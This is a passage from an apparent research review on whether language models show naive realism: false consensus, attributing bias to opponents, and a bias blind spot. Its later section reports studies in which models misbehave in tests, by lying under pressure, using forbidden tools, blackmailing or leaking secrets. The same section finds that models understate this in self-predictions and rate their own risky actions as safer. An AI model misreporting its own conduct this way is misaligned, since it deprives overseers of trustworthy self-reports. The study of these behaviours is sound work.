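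The researchers also varied how much the model reasoned before its final estimate. The model gave only a number, gave a number with reasons, reasoned step by step, or reasoned step by step and then reread and revised its reasoning. In the supermarket story, Claude 3's gap fell from 25.5 to 6.6 with step-by-step reasoning and to 2.3 with revision. Mixtral's gap fell to 14.6 with step-by-step reasoning but rose to 46.6 with revision. Revision also nearly tripled GPT-4's gap, to 24.5.

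Choi and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning can reduce the effect, but some of the apparent reductions are large errors in the opposite direction. After revising its reasoning, Claude 3 had a gap of −40.0 in the term paper story and −48.8 in the speeding ticket story, where the characters that paid the fine expected far fewer people to pay than the characters that contested it did. Reasoning changed the estimates a lot, but there's little sign that it made them more accurate.

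In the experiment, these models' estimates often shifted toward whichever choice the conversation had just attributed to them. This gives little reason to think that their own views caused the shift.

### When your own choice is evidence

Even a real gap isn't necessarily a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about what other people would choose. That person is a sample of one from the population, and if they know nothing else about the question, they should give that sample weight when estimating what others think.

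Suppose your knowledge of your peers is worth as much as having watched *a* of them sign and *b* of them refuse. Once you count your own choice as one more observation, your best estimate of the share who would sign is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 1) if you would sign, and

a / (a + b + 1) if you would refuse.

The rational gap between signers and refusers is therefore 1 / (a + b + 1).

With a uniform prior, which treats every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely, a and b are both 1. Signers should then estimate 2/3, or 67 percent, and refusers 1/3, or 33 percent. The students whom Ross and his colleagues asked to wear a sandwich board came close to this, averaging 62 and 33 percent. But with a prior worth 100 balanced observations, a and b are both 50. Signers should then estimate 51/101, or 50.5 percent, and refusers 50/101, or 49.5 percent, which shrinks the rational gap from 33 points to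 1.

We can also use the formula to find how much prior knowledge would make a given gap reasonable. In the supermarket story, GPT-4's gap of 8.3 points would be reasonable for someone whose prior knowledge was equivalent to seeing about 11 people's choices, and Claude 3's gap of 25.5 points would be reasonable if it was equivalent to seeing about 3. Mixtral's gap of 40.5 points is too large even for a uniform prior.

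The training data of a model trained on much of the internet includes many polls on issues such as abortion and gun control. On those issues, the model's prior should be worth thousands of observations, so its own answer should hardly affect its estimate. A larger gap would be easier to defend for the supermarket commercial, because the training data may include little about it apart from the 1977 results.

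However, Dawes's argument also fits models badly because a model, unlike a student judging other students, isn't a member of the group it is judging. Its answer is evidence about people only to the extent that training has made it answer as they do, and developers may deliberately use post-training to make it answer differently. When researchers write in the model's choice themselves, that choice is no evidence about real students, because the researchers write in each option equally often.

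### A stricter test

Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement proposed a way to tell sensible use of your own choice from error in *The truly false consensus effect* (1994). They compared people's estimates with the true percentages. For each statement, the error is

error = estimated percentage who agree − actual percentage who agree

To test for this bias, researchers check whether a person's errors in estimating agreement correlate with the person's own answers across many statements. Someone who reasons as Dawes recommends, from a prior that suits the statements, should show no correlation on average. A positive correlation means the person overestimates agreement with the statements they endorse, relative to those they reject. Krueger and Clement found such correlations in people, and warning participants about the bias didn't remove it.

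Suppose a model supports policies A and B and opposes C and D, and that polls put public support for the four at 60, 40, 60 and 40 percent. If the model estimates 65, 45, 55 and 35, it is 5 points too high on the policies it supports and 5 points too low on those it opposes, so its errors correlate perfectly with its own answers. If it estimates 65, 35, 65 and 35, its errors are just as large, but they overstate the majority on each policy and have zero correlation with its own answers.

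This test would suit language models better than the 1977 design. It needs no second group, so it doesn't matter if a model gives the same answer every time. It requires the model's stance on many questions with known poll results, and its estimates of those results, collected in separate conversations. Studies that compare models with polls have mostly collected only the estimates.

### Harris, Trump and the polls

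In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared five polls by established organisations with answers that nine model configurations had given almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompts asked what percentages of voters would say in exit polls that they viewed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably or unfavourably.

All nine models overestimated how many people viewed Harris favourably. The median prediction was around 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged well above 80 percent. Internet access didn't reliably help. For Trump, the errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll.

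The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts asked about voters on election day, while three of the five polls surveyed all adults. That difference could hardly explain an error of 30 points. The averages also include only the models that gave predictions. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, gave them for Trump but refused to give them for Harris.

Parikh and colleagues caution that they measured the models' predictions about the public and not the models' preferences, so the Harris result doesn't establish false consensus, which would mean that the models liked Harris and assumed everyone else did. If the models had been projecting a preference for Harris, we would also expect them to underestimate Trump's popularity consistently, and they didn't.

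The researchers suggest the difference may come from the training text. Trump had been in the news for a decade, but Harris had become a candidate only months earlier, so the models had less text about her to learn from. That text may also have come disproportionately from places where she was popular.

The effects of skewed training text are hard to distinguish from projection, because the text can shape both a model's answers and its estimates of how others would answer. A model trained on mostly pro-Harris articles might both favour Harris and overestimate her popularity, without either causing the other. Krueger and Clement's correlation would then be positive even without projection. To test for projection, an experimenter could use further training to change a model's stance without giving it new information about public opinion, and check whether its poll estimates also change.

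### Unanimous answers from a divided public

Many researchers estimate public opinion by having a model answer as one member of the public after another and counting the answers. This usually makes groups look far more united than they are. The method can produce false unanimity even when the model has learned the true split, so this result alone doesn't show that the model overestimates agreement.

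Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, set out why. Suppose a share p of a group holds the majority view, and a model playing a member of the group gives that view with probability q. The chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The slope of r with respect to q is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half, so a model matches most often by always giving the majority answer. With a 60–40 split, a model that copies the split matches 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and a model that always gives the majority answer matches 60 percent. The second model's answers would appear to estimate that everyone agrees.

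Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on survey questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration, using 395 personas that combined sex, race, education and religion. They used the probabilities the models assigned to each option, so a low sampling temperature can't explain the results. On immigration, answering in the same proportions as each group would have matched real respondents 45 percent of the time, and always giving each group's most common answer would have matched 59 percent. All four models scored 55 percent, so they leaned toward the popular answers. GPT-4 did so less on abortion, where it scored 49 percent and the two benchmarks were 44 and 56 percent.

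The explanation that Li and colleagues favour is that training rewards models for matching. This doesn't fit the first stage of training very well. There, if 60 percent of the relevant texts take one side, the model's average penalty for its predictions,

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

is smallest when q is 0.6. Predicting text should therefore preserve a 60–40 split. Post-training, which often rewards the single answer that raters like best, seems a more likely source of the uniformity. Li and colleagues also consider skewed training text, and the two explanations are compatible, since skewed text could affect which answer a model takes to be the most common.

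The simulated public also changed with the amount of detail in the personas. When the prompts specified at most sex, race and education, GPT-4's leading answer on abortion was that it should always be a matter of personal choice. When they also specified religion, the leading answer was that the law should allow it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Among real respondents, about half chose the first answer and 23 percent chose the second. If GPT-4's answers revealed what it believed about Americans, they shouldn't have changed so much with how the simulated public was constructed.

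Asking the model directly how a group would answer gives very different results from having it play members of that group. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, which made 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, GPT-4o-mini either played a member of the group 20 times or estimated in a single reply how the group's answers would be distributed.

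In the role-play, the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. The standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.423 lower than the real answers' standard deviation. When it estimated the distribution directly, the standard deviation was 0.042 higher, so the model slightly overstated how divided the groups were. The direct estimates were also closer to the survey overall in 77 percent of the combinations.

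The model's role-played groups were nearly unanimous, but it described the same groups as divided, so its repetitive role-play is poor evidence that it overestimates consensus. Its direct estimates of average opinion were least accurate for conservative and very conservative groups. Gong and colleagues measured the size of these errors but not their direction, so the errors could come from projection, skewed text or something else.

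### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. More recent studies include a few relevant results, but none provides the stricter test.

In a pilot for *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), Chinese models rated how plausible various statements were, and 80 percent of the ratings were 2 or lower. When the models rated what proportion of society holds each view, with 5 meaning almost everyone, only 47 percent of the ratings were that low. The models evidently distinguished between how plausible a view is and how many people hold it. This counts against the crudest kind of projection, in which a model assumes that nobody holds a view it rejects. But the two scales measure different things, so the comparison can't show whether a model's own judgment partly influenced its estimates.

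In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) recreated the 1977 study and 11 other classic experiments with simulated participants. They ran all 12 on ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, and let the simulated participants make their own choices. The headline scores combine the false consensus study with studies of framing, anchoring and probability judgments, so a model can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to false consensus.

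There is little reason to assume that models share the human tendency to overestimate how many people agree with them. In their original paper, Liu and colleagues note that the models usually recognised the classic studies but still failed to behave like the participants. The team later revised the scoring, and *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the simulated results showed either no effect or the opposite effect where people had shown one.

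One of the other 11 experiments examined nearly the opposite of false consensus. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students thought their peers were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they themselves were. Many were privately uneasy and assumed they were unusual. Students rated their peers' comfort 1.71 points higher than their own. Among the simulated students, Liu and colleagues found a median difference of 0.63 points in the same direction. Models that only projected their own answers onto their peers would have shown no difference. The smaller gap might reflect some projection, but it could also arise if the models' answers to both questions clustered around the same few numbers.

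## Do models see bias or bad motives in people who disagree?

Naive realists attribute an opponent's opinion to prejudice, self-interest or ignorance rather than to reasons or evidence. This is called bias attribution. No published study appears to have directly tested whether language models do this to people who disagree with them, but several have tested something similar.

### How much suspicion is reasonable?

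Thinking that someone who disagrees with you is probably wrong can be perfectly sensible. Suppose you and a friend both answer a yes-or-no question. You are right 90 percent of the time, your friend is right 70 percent of the time, and your mistakes are independent. You disagree only when exactly one of you is right:

you right, friend wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

you wrong, friend right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

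So you disagree 34 percent of the time, and you are right in 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 percent, of those disagreements. When you agree, the chance that your friend is wrong is only 0.03 / 0.66, or about 5 percent. A fair judge in your position would therefore trust a friend's answer much less after a disagreement. The judge's confidence in their own answer would also fall, from 90 to 79 percent, while a naive realist's might not.

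People can be wrong without being biased. Suppose a third of each person's mistakes come from bias and the rest from missing information or carelessness. Bias then explains your friend's answer in about 26 percent of your disagreements and your own in about 7 percent, so it is rational to attribute bias to your friend somewhat more often than to yourself. Evidence of naive realism would be a larger gap than the facts justify, or an accusation of bias where an honest mistake would explain the answer just as well.

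Nobody can establish figures like 90 and 70 for a contested question, because no accepted method settles who was right. If two people are equally reliable, each is right in half of their disagreements, and no gap is justified. A model that outperforms most people at mathematics has good reason to trust its answer to a mathematical problem, but its record in mathematics is little evidence that it is right about abortion.

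### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would have a model judge people who differ only in whether they share its stance. It could work like this:

1. Establish the model's stance on a contested question, with many wordings and no persona.
2. Describe two people with the same education, the same experience and the same time spent on the question. One shares the model's stance and the other rejects it. In half of the runs, swap their opinions.
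3. In separate conversations, have the model rate each person's bias, knowledge and reasoning, and estimate the chance that the person is mistaken.
4. Repeat with other questions and with models that take the opposite stance.

The test needs ratings of knowledge and reasoning because students in Pronin's studies who disagreed with a peer mostly gave the peer less credit for having good reasons, and alleged only slightly more bias. The model's estimate of each person's chance of being mistaken shows how much of the gap between their ratings a calculation like the one above could justify. If the model gives both people the same chance of being mistaken but rates the one who disagrees with it as far more biased, doubt about that person's answer can't explain the difference.

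The fourth step matters because the opponents of some policy may really be more biased than its supporters, or the training text may often describe them that way. If model A supports the policy and model B opposes it,

effect of disagreement = ½ × [(A's rating of opponents − A's rating of supporters) + (B's rating of supporters − B's rating of opponents)]

Suppose A rates the opponents' bias at 5 and the supporters' at 3, while B rates both at 4. A's ratings alone would suggest that disagreement added 2 points. The formula gives 1, and the other point comes from a low opinion of the policy's opponents that both models share.

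Models from different companies often take the same side, so a suitable B may be hard to find. An experimenter could train a copy of the model to take the other side, or balance questions on which the model agrees with the political left against those on which it agrees with the right. Balancing the questions would cancel out a general tendency to think worse of one political camp, but not a prejudice specific to one question.

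Models may recognise classic psychology experiments, so *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares a "named" condition, in which the prompt states which experiment the model is taking part in, with a "blind" one that presents the same task without psychological vocabulary. A direct test of naive realism should also be blind, because a prompt that mentions research on bias encourages the model to give the textbook answer.

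### The charitable reading of a whistleblower

The best evidence on how models explain other people's behaviour concerns motive attribution, or judging why someone acted. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a scenario in which a physician discovers that a colleague is billing for services never provided. The physician either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two samples of 125 and 742 people rated the physician's character and four possible motives from 1 to 6.

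The table shows how much each rating changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The figures for people come from the smaller sample, whose version of the story presented the fraud as a recent event on their own team.

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
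| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

People and models both rated the physician who reported the fraud more favorably than the one who kept quiet, but people had more mixed views of his motives. They rated the whistleblower as more dutiful and more intent on harming the colleague, but no more concerned for others than the physician who kept quiet. Every model rated the whistleblower as more concerned for others. Averaged over all the conditions, the models' ratings were 1.13 points higher than people's for concern for others and 1.07 points lower for the wish to harm.

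The models answered as simulated respondents with a given age, gender and student status. These details changed the ratings very little, so the results are probably better evidence of the models' default answers than those of most persona studies. The ratings also bunched at the top of the scale, which is a larger worry. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 percent of the simulated respondents gave the maximum score on all three questions about duty.

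In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 with four newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four rated the physician who reported the fraud higher than people did on concern for others, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and lower on intent to harm, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

The models might give these charitable ratings only because post-training taught them to avoid accusing people of malice, while something like the accusation remained in their internal calculations. Wu and Shi checked this in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose internal numbers researchers can inspect. They used linear probes, simple formulas trained to read one property from those numbers. They trained each probe to recognise one motive, using short stories about 70 everyday events, written in versions that differed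 only in the stated motive.

Wu and Shi then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on a common scale. On this scale, 1 is the level for stories that state the motive and 0 is the level for stories that state a contrasting one. When the physician reported the fraud inside the clinic, the readings were:

| | Probe | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
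| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two hostile motives, the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance, so the probes gave no evidence of suspicion that the ratings left out. But Gemma's ratings of duty and concern for others were well above the probe's readings, so if any ratings were insincere, it was these favorable ones.

The probe could detect a wish to harm, since its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story said outright that the physician wanted to harm his colleague. Pushing Gemma's internal state toward the pattern for a wish to harm also brought its ratings of both hostile motives to about the human level, so that pattern can affect its answers. Still, a probe detects only patterns that fit its formula, and Gemma is one fairly small model. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on Claude.

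### Charity needs a reason to stop

The gap was wider when people and Gemma explained the behaviour in their own words. In a similar story, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers, and what he does about it differs between versions. Between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of people's answers, depending on the version, said he wanted to harm, take revenge on or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version, and 0 to 1 percent of its completions gave such a motive.

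Wu and Shi then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and the share rose to between 55 and 93 percent. A sentence about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment left the share between 0 and 7 percent. Gemma can attribute malice, but the story has to include a reason for it.

The test for naive realism is whether models treat disagreement with their own stance as such a reason. The whistleblower studies can't settle this, because the person they describe does something the models probably approve of. Most of the models in Wu and Dreher's experiment rated the physician's character higher when he reported the fraud. A naive realist who sided with whistleblowers would also attribute good motives to them.

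Gemma's ratings of the physician who stayed silent give some idea of how it judges someone it doesn't side with. It rated the physician lower than people did on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37 points) and concern for others (by 0.85), so it doesn't judge everyone generously. In the story about Stephan, all of Gemma's completions named self-interest when he kept quiet, compared with 81 percent of people's answers.

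Gemma's low ratings of the silent physician's good motives resemble how Pronin's students judged peers who disagreed with them. But Gemma also rated the physician lower than people did on self-interest and the wish to harm, which doesn't look like hostility. Keeping quiet about fraud also isn't an opinion, since someone may agree completely that fraud is wrong and stay silent out of fear.

A better comparison would use an act that models disagree about. If one model approves of a civil servant leaking secret documents and another disapproves, both could be asked why the civil servant did it. If they gave different motives, the story itself would be unlikely to explain the difference.

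### Opponents of a persona

Other researchers studying how models judge political opponents have usually assigned the model a side. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) asked simulated Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties on morality, intelligence, hard work and open-mindedness. They measured how much more favourably each party was rated by its own members than by its opponents. Among real Americans, this gap was about 1.6 points for each party.

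The gap in the simulations depended heavily on how the prompt described the person. Mistral Small's gap in ratings of Democrats was 0.05 when it received only a list of questions and answers about the person's age, party and other characteristics, and 1.02 when it received a long life story in the form of an interview. A longer biography shouldn't have increased the gap twentyfold if the hostility came from Mistral's own stance. More plausibly, the fuller description helped the model imitate a partisan.

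GPT-4o, with a different method, came closer to the human gap, at 1.26 for Democrats. But its simulated partisans were far too alike. Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's d, which is

d = difference between the averages / standard deviation

For the ratings of Democrats, the average gap was smaller in the GPT-4o simulation than among people, but d was larger (3.63 compared with 2.21) because GPT-4o's answers varied only about half as much. Dividing each gap by its d gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for people. A researcher who looked only at d would conclude that the model was more hostile than people are.

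*Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) found that assigned beliefs affected whom a model was willing to learn from in a simulation. The model played people with a given political preference, who first saw how four sources did on a meaningless pattern-recognition task and what those sources thought about politics. They then chose which source's answer to see. Given a choice between a source who usually shared their politics but did no better than chance and one who usually disagreed but was right 80 percent of the time, they chose the one who shared their politics at least 70 percent of the time.

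Treating political disagreement as a sign of generally poor judgment would be very close to naive realism, and people in the original experiment, by Marks and colleagues in 2019, made a similar mistake. In the simulation, though, the models may only have been imitating partisans, or they may have preferred people who agreed with them without judging anyone's competence. The three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, are also old.

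### Motivated reasoning with and without a persona

Partisans may also judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. This could indirectly lead them to see bias in people who disagree, since someone who accepts a seemingly weak argument looks foolish or dishonest.

Partisan personas seem to make models more likely to see bias or bad motives in people who disagree. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with a neutral persona generally gave little endorsement to messages that used persuasion techniques, and that partisan personas made their endorsements much more polarized. Models with a left-leaning persona endorsed messages with persuasion techniques less than messages without them, but this difference almost vanished with a right-leaning persona. The models evidently portrayed left-leaning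 and right-leaning people as responding differently to manipulation, which may not match how real partisans respond.

Without a persona, models mostly don't show the motivated reasoning found in people. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on American political opinion with ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. In one of the original experiments, telling people they would have to justify their party affiliation made them more likely to agree with their party about an energy law. In another, people who read that the parties were polarized on the issue followed their party more closely, both in their opinions and in how strong they found the arguments.

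Pate and colleagues checked whether the experimental conditions that raised people's support for a policy also raised the models' support. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Of the 22 combinations of model and experiment with enough answers to compare, only three had a statistically significant positive correlation, and the highest was 0.53. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to give an opinion so often that the researchers couldn't compare it with people in any of the four experiments.

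This is weaker evidence of fair-mindedness than it may seem. A prompt to justify one's party affiliation is unlikely to affect a model that has no party. The researchers compared the models with Democratic respondents where they could, because models tend to lean left, but they didn't establish each model's stance on the policies. A model might ignore party cues and still be unfair to arguments against its own stance.

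*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) offers indirect evidence by comparing the emotions that people and three models associated with political words. People associated anger, disgust, fear and sadness mainly with Republicans, and trust and joy with Democrats. The models' associations with both parties were less emotional, and all three models associated more trust with Republicans. If these models lean left, as many do on questionnaires, this result doesn't fit with hostility toward political opponents. But associations with a party's name may be a poor guide to how a model would judge a particular person who rejects its answer.

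### "You don't really believe that"

The model's own view matters more directly when a user states a belief that the model judges to be false. A model can only accuse someone of holding a view for bad reasons if it accepts that they hold it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether models accept this, which asks "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

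The published version of the study covered 24 models and 1,000 statements, half true and half altered to be false. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2 percent of users' true beliefs and 64.4 percent of their false ones. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were over 90 percent and 14.4 percent. James Zou, the senior author, gives the example of a user who thinks people use only a tenth of their brains. The model might reply, "you don't really believe that humans use 10% of the brain".

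That sounds like an extreme naive realist, someone so sure of the facts that they can't imagine anyone honestly seeing things differently. But the models did much better when the false belief belonged to somebody else, so they were clearly able to represent a person who is wrong. Newer models acknowledged the false beliefs of a third person, such as James or Mary, 95 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent when the belief was stated in the first person.

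Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, attribute most of the failure to confusion about the task. In 43 percent of the written reasoning they sampled from ten open models, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true, which nobody had asked it to do. When the claim was false, this kind of reasoning led to the correct answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for other reasoning.

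They then added an instruction not to check the facts. For beliefs that began with "I believe", "I think", "I suppose" or "I am certain", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent. An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37.2 percent. Such a large improvement from one added sentence suggests that the models can accept honest disagreement.

The phrasing of the belief also made a large difference. Accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". Part of the gap for "remember" may come from the meaning of the word, since strictly speaking nobody can remember something that never happened. But that doesn't explain the 49-point gap for "I am certain". Among the five largest models, accuracy on false claims held up when the user was 80 percent confident and dropped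 by 18 to 48 points when the user was 100 percent confident. Perhaps models respond to total confidence in a falsehood by correcting it instead of answering the question.

Training that rewards factual accuracy could easily produce this habit, and correcting a false claim is often useful. But on a contested question, the habit could do harm if a model corrected a user's opinion when it should have acknowledged it. Neither study tested contested questions, since every statement was clearly true or false. Neither study tested how the models explain why someone holds a false belief, so the results don't show whether the models would attribute it to bias.

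Models can also give considerable weight to people who contradict them. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models answered questions after seeing what others had supposedly said. The same opinions moved their answers much more when the prompt attributed them to human experts than to friends or other language models, even when the experts were wrong. When a person and another model gave conflicting answers, a model that changed its answer tended to switch to the person's if the prompt called that person an expert, but to the other model's if the prompt called the person a friend.

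This counts against the idea that models dismiss anyone who disagrees. However, a naive realist may also defer to an expert, assuming the expert has information they lack. Disagreement between people with equal credentials and the same information is a harder case, so the direct test has to match them on both.

### Blame that depends on the role

Psychologists use the broader term attribution for how people explain events and behaviour. Some research on attribution in models concerns blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models' judgments with people's on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a platoon leader and a soldier know that there are workers in a building, but their general doesn't. The general lets the platoon leader choose the target, and the strike injures the workers. The models only partly agreed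 with people, and larger models agreed more.

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models explained people's behaviour differently depending on their social identity. A direct test of naive realism should therefore keep names, genders and backgrounds the same for people on both sides. Otherwise, prejudice about identity could be mistaken for a reaction to disagreement. Neither of these studies examined people who disagreed with the model.

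Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested a kind of unfairness closer to naive realism. In people, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures and character or ability for other people's. The researchers looked for it in agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. They wrote 200 records of failed tasks and deliberately left the cause unclear. For example, a program might have timed out because of a slow server or bad settings.

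Each model read every record twice, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Both times it had to blame either the agent or something external, such as vague instructions. Since the record was the same, a consistent judge would give the same answer in both roles.

In the 100 records where two agents had worked together, GPT-5.1 showed the human pattern in 23 percent of cases, excusing the agent when it played the agent and blaming the agent when it played the reviewer. It did the opposite in 3 percent. A model that answered at random would change its answer equally often in both directions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. For GPT-5 the figures were 23 and 10 percent, so more of its inconsistency could be noise.

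The models hadn't failed at anything themselves, since GPT-5.1 generated the records and the prompt assigned the roles. The asymmetry may therefore be another effect of role-play. It also concerns who caused a failure, whereas naive realism concerns why people hold different opinions. Still, changing the role changed whom the models blamed, even with the same evidence, and developers assign such roles when they have one agent check another's work.

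Li and colleagues report that telling an agent to "be objective" usually produced defensive justifications. They had more success training a small model to state the explanation its role suggested, argue against it, and then decide from the evidence. On financial questions where the true cause of each failure was known, this model identified the cause 71 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 55 percent for three larger models that received prompts for both roles.

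The pattern was quite different when the other party was a human user instead of another agent: GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 percent of the records, and never blamed the user or other outside causes in both roles. Developers have good reason to train a model not to blame customers, so this may reflect courtesy more than fairness. The model could also judge users who disagree with it less generously than its answers show, but nobody has tested this yet.

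## Do models treat themselves as less biased than others?

A language model would have a bias blind spot if it rated its own judgments as less biased than those of other models or people when its measured bias was no lower than theirs. No direct test of this seems to have been published, but some studies test something similar, and others measure biases that a model's self-ratings would have to reflect if it had no blind spot.

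As with a single person, a high score on the human *Bias blind spot* scale would be weak evidence that a model is wrong about itself. But an experimenter can also measure a model's bias, and subtract the real difference from the claimed one:

blind spot = (rated bias of others − rated bias of self) − (measured bias of others − measured bias of self)

Suppose a model estimates that irrelevant details change 10 percent of its own verdicts and 25 percent of other models' verdicts. If the true figure is 20 percent for all the models, its blind spot is 15 points. If the true figures are 10 and 25 percent, its blind spot is 0 because its estimates are accurate.

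### What models predict about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came closest to this design. They measured how often nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, misbehaved in standard tests. They also described each situation to each model and asked how many times out of 100 it would misbehave, then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general".

The table shows each prediction's average error, in percentage points, compared with what the models actually did. A negative number means the prediction was too low.

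| | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

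On average, the models' predictions about themselves were 15 points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general. On a knowledge test, where a higher score is better, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Both differences flatter the models, and they are hard to justify unless these models really do behave better than AI agents in general.

The wording of the questions could also explain why models answer differently about themselves and about AI agents in general. "Would you" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI agents in general invites an estimate of frequency. In a follow-up with six of the models, 72 percent of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the question changed. When Blandfort and Pawar asked these six models about one another by name, they denied that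 any of them would use a forbidden tool, so they weren't making an exception for themselves.

Most of these behaviors are also misconduct rather than biased judgment. One test did measure demographic bias, but it recorded which group a model's decisions favored, and favoring either group would not make the model look good.

The self-reports contained very little information about the particular model. They correlated at only 0.04 with the model's own behaviour across situations. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions, but its answers about AI agents in general correlated with its behaviour about as strongly (0.28). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe AI assistants in general and add a favorable bias. The introspection illusion helps explain the human blind spot, but it may not apply to models because they may not be introspecting at all.

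Models also apply a double standard when they judge actions that have already happened. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested ten models on 4,500 samples and found that they rated an action as less risky when they thought they had just taken it than when another model had. After being forced to click a phishing link in an experiment, models rated the click as 20 percent less risky than when they judged it in isolation. This resembles a blind spot, but it concerns risk rather than bias.

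Asking a model whether it is biased is an unreliable way to measure its bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still show bias in indirect ones. Using other models to measure the bias creates another problem. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agree with the model's self-description in a way that human ratings of the same behaviour don't. An experimenter who relied on LLM judges might therefore miss biases that the model doesn't recognise in itself.

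### The same statement from a different source

A simple way to measure a judge's bias is to change only the stated author of a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 50 statements each on 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. The four models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to a person of unspecified nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

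When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of judge and writer, and usually around 95 percent. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, where DeepSeek's agreement was 92 percent with its own statements but only 56 percent with Grok's.

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 points overall. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points could be due to chance. Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model made much less difference, always under one point.

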